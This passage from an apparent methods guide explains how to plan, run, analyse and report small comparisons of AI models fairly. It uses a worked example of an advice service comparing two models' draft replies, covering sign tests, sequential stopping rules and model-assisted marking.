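Dropping items after seeing the marks can distort a comparison even more. Suppose A and B both score 14 out of 20, and each solves four items that the other misses. The tester rereads the four that A missed, decides that three are ambiguous, and removes them. A now has 14 out of 17 (82%) and B has 11 out of 17 (65%). The three items may be ambiguous, but the tester didn't check the four that B missed for the same problem.

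Finally, the tester can keep adding items and stop when the result looks good. Suppose the tester repeats the sign test after every split item and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the models are equal, this produces a false winner within twenty split items about 11% of the time, compared with 4% for a single test after the twentieth. A tester who continues indefinitely is certain to find a false winner eventually.

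### A plan on one page

A written plan prevents these problems because the tester makes the choices before knowing which model they favour. Suppose an adviser at a tenants' advice service wants to know whether model A or model B writes better draft replies to emails about rent deposits. Before testing, the adviser writes the following plan and sends it to a colleague, so that someone else has a dated copy.

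| Decision | The adviser's plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | One model more often writes a reply that the service could send without correcting it. |
| Target population | The 640 emails about deposits that the service received from January to October 2026, with personal details removed |
| Random draw | Number the emails by date and draw twenty by computer, with the date of the plan, 20261102, as the seed. |
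| Settings and dates | Both websites on 9 and 10 November, with default reasoning effort, web search and memory off, and a new chat for each email |
| Runs | One per email. A refusal counts as a failure. After a technical error, try once more. |
| Rubric | A reply passes if it gives the right deadline and next step and makes no false statement about the law. Two advisers mark blind and discuss any disagreements. |
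| Main comparison | A against B by the sign test, two-sided, at the 5% level |
| Stopping rule | Stop after twenty emails, whatever the result. |

Anyone with the seed, the numbered list and the same software can repeat the draw. Using the date as the seed makes it harder to try several draws and keep a favourite. The adviser also needs a rule for unusable emails, such as duplicates, and should apply it before giving any emails to either model.

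The plan also lets the adviser see the test's limits before marking forty replies, and decide whether they are acceptable. With twenty emails, one model must lead by at least six for a significant result, so a moderate difference will probably go undetected.

Things may still go wrong during the test. Adamczewski planned to spend at most $300 per problem, but OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software used an older model's. The real prices were about twice as high. Adamczewski recalculated the costs and didn't count one solution, which had cost $405. The paper also explains that the model was shown the wrong remaining budget while it worked and might otherwise have paced itself differently. Recalculating the costs could not fix this flaw, but reporting it lets readers judge how much it matters.

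### From the marks to the final paragraph

Suppose A's replies pass on 15 emails and B's on 11. Both models pass on nine, A alone on six, B alone on two, and neither on three. With eight split items, the p-value is

2 × (1 + 8 + 28)/256 = 0.29

The estimated gap of 20 percentage points needs its own confidence interval. One method suited to small samples adds 0.5 to the count for each of the four possible outcomes, then applies the usual formula for paired results. It gives a 95% interval from 7 points in B's favour to 44 points in A's.

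An enthusiastic adviser might write:

> Model A is 36% more accurate than model B on housing law, scoring 75% against 55% in our test.

The arithmetic is correct, since 15 is 36% more than 11. But the test covered only emails about deposits, and the sentence presents an uncertain lead as an established fact. A sounder version would be:

> On 9 and 10 November 2026, we gave models A and B twenty emails drawn at random from the 640 we received about deposits this year up to October. A's replies met our standard on 15 emails and B's on 11. A alone passed on six and B alone on two (sign test, p = 0.29), so we can't say with confidence which is better for such emails. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 points in B's favour to 44 points in A's. We will use A for now, as it costs the same as B, and an adviser will check every draft. We plan to investigate A's failure on all three emails about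 renewed tenancies.

The adviser can reasonably choose A. With a uniform prior, there is a 91% chance that A is better, which is enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision.

### What to publish

Readers can check a small test almost completely if the tester publishes:

- the plan, its date and any departures from it
- every prompt exactly as sent, and every answer in full
- the rubric and each marker's original marks, including those later changed in discussion
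- a table with each model's result on each item
- every excluded item or run, the reason, and the scores with it included
- the tester's interests, such as a job with one of the companies, free access to a model or a public position on AI

A tester who uses private emails may have to publish altered versions or let an outside reviewer read the originals. Publishing only some of the material limits what readers can check. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI released the prompts for only ten of its 372 results, so readers can't tell how much the prompts helped with the rest.

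The tester's tastes matter, as do any financial interests. According to Adamczewski's paper, Bloom's selection favours topics that Bloom likes, and seven of the 68 problems concern one of them, Sidon sets (sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum). Davis likewise disclosed being an AI skeptic.

A paired test needs the item-by-item table. *evalci*, a free Python library that runs on an ordinary laptop, uses a layout with one row per answer and columns for the item, model and score. Columns for the topic and run are optional. A tester can keep this table in a spreadsheet and save it as a CSV file, which the library reads directly.

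From this table, *evalci* calculates Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for each model and compares any two models with a paired test, using the exact sign test when there are fewer than 25 split items. For partial credit, such as the thirds in Davis's scores, it offers a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen items and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the observed one. With more than two models, it tests every pair and applies the Holm correction to all the comparisons, including those the tester doesn't plan to report.

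The library uses the bootstrap to calculate its interval for the gap between two models, which Arawjo advises against for fewer than 100 items. Its quick formula for planning a test's size doesn't account for models tending to fail the same items, so it usually overestimates how many items a paired test needs. The library can't detect whether the tester dropped items before making the table.

### Adding items without inflating the error rate

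After a result of six splits to two, the adviser may want to test more emails. Adding a few and repeating the sign test on the whole set is a form of early stopping, which makes false winners more likely. The adviser can instead analyse a new batch separately, or include a sequential rule in the original plan. A sequential rule requires stronger evidence at each look at the results, to allow for the repeated testing.

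Here is a rule that needs only a tally of split items. Keep drawing items at random until one of two things happens:

- One model has won ten more split items than the other. Declare it the winner.
- Each model has won at least five. Stop without a winner.

The test always ends by the eighteenth split. If the models are equally good, the rule declares a false winner 3.8% of the time, a figure calculated by counting the possible sequences of splits. The tester can look at the tally after every item without raising this figure.

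The benchmark for how much marking the rule saves is a sign test after exactly 17 split items, which has a false alarm rate of 4.9%. If A alone solves 25% of items and B alone solves 5%, the rule finds A better 84% of the time, compared with 86% for the fixed test.

| True situation | Average items, sequential rule | Average items, fixed test |
|---|---|---|
| A alone solves 25%, B alone 5% | about 46 | about 57 |
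| Each alone solves 15% | about 41 | about 57 |

The saving is therefore about a fifth when the gap is large and more than a quarter when there is none. Twenty items are still too few for a conclusive test, because even a model that wins every split needs ten splits, which takes about 33 items. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because the test ends when that model is doing well.

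### Letting a model mark the rest

The adviser could also have a language model mark a much larger set of replies and use the hand-marked ones to correct its bias. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the estimated success rate is

average model mark on the large set + average of (human mark − model mark) on the hand-marked set

The first part is precise but possibly biased. The second part estimates the bias and removes it. If the large set has N replies and the hand-marked set has n, the variance of the estimate is

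Var(model mark)/N + Var(human mark − model mark)/n

Suppose the adviser wants to know A's success rate on all 640 emails. The marking model passes 80% of A's replies to the 620 emails outside the original test. On the twenty test emails, its marks match the advisers' for 18 replies, but it passes two that they failed. The average correction is therefore −2/20, or −10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 70%.

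The marking model's marks have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and the differences on the hand-marked replies have a variance of 0.10 − 0.10² = 0.09. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/620 + 0.09/20), or 6.9 points. With the twenty hand-marked replies alone, it would be 9.7 points. To reach 6.9 points by hand, the advisers would have to mark about 39 replies, so the method saves them from marking about 19 more.

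The saving depends on how often the marking model disagrees with the human markers. The next table assumes a success rate of 75% and a marking model that is too generous as often as it is too strict.

| Disagreement with human marks | Hand-marked replies that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 5% | 67 |
| 10% | 35 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 34% | 11 |

At 20% disagreement, the twenty hand-marked replies are worth slightly less when combined with the marking model's marks than on their own. At 34%, roughly the rate that Sorani and colleagues found for research proofs, the method loses almost half of their value. Giving the model's marks a weight below 1 avoids most of this loss. At 20% disagreement, a weight of about 0.45 raises the equivalent number of hand-marked replies from 18 to 25.

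Twenty hand-marked replies are also too few to measure the disagreement well. If the marking model agreed with the hand marks on all twenty, the second part of the variance would be zero and the interval would be far too narrow, just as it is when the usual formula is applied to a perfect score. A tester who plans to use this method should hand-mark a hundred or more items, drawn at random from the same population as the large set. To compare two models, the tester can use the same formulas with the difference between the models' marks on each item.

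### Turning a failure into a new test

To find out why A failed on all three emails about renewed tenancies, the adviser can write ten pairs of emails that are identical except that the tenancy in one of them has been renewed. Drawing more emails at random would help little, because most of them would be about something else. If A passes on all ten ordinary versions and fails on six of the renewed ones, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.031. This would be good evidence that renewal itself makes A more likely to fail, at least in emails like these.

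The ten pairs don't show how much the fault matters in practice, but the adviser can estimate this by counting the emails about renewed tenancies among the 640. If there are 96, or 15%, and A fails on about 60% of such emails, the fault would spoil roughly 9% of all its replies. This estimate is rough because invented emails may be harder or easier than real ones.

### Does planning spoil a quick test?

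Many people run a small test because it is quick. They change a prompt when the first answer looks odd, follow up on an interesting mistake, and stop when they have seen enough. A fixed plan would prevent much of this improvising, and may seem excessive for someone choosing between two subscriptions.

The objection is largely right for a private choice, because the tester bears the consequences of a mistake and can switch models next month. Free exploration is also the best way to find new types of failure, since nobody can plan a test for a mistake they haven't thought of. An existence claim doesn't need a fixed number of attempts either, as with GPT-6 Astra's disproof of the conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem".

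The objection is much weaker when the tester publishes a rate or names a winner. Readers can't see the discarded prompts and dropped items, and they may choose a model based on the result. The extra work is also small compared with the marking, since the adviser's plan fits on a page.

A tester can score a model under fixed rules, then make further attempts outside those rules and keep the results separate. Adamczewski reports GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score as 2 out of 68, from one attempt per problem under fixed rules, at a total cost of roughly $20,000. Further attempts with larger budgets and varying settings brought the number of solved problems to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Adamczewski reports these attempts separately and warns readers not to treat them as a benchmark score.

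It is usually better to explore on old or borrowed problems, changing the prompts and the rubric freely, and then write the plan and test it on all twenty new problems. Someone with only twenty problems can instead explore on the first ten and run the planned test on the other ten, but with ten items the sign test can detect only a very large gap.
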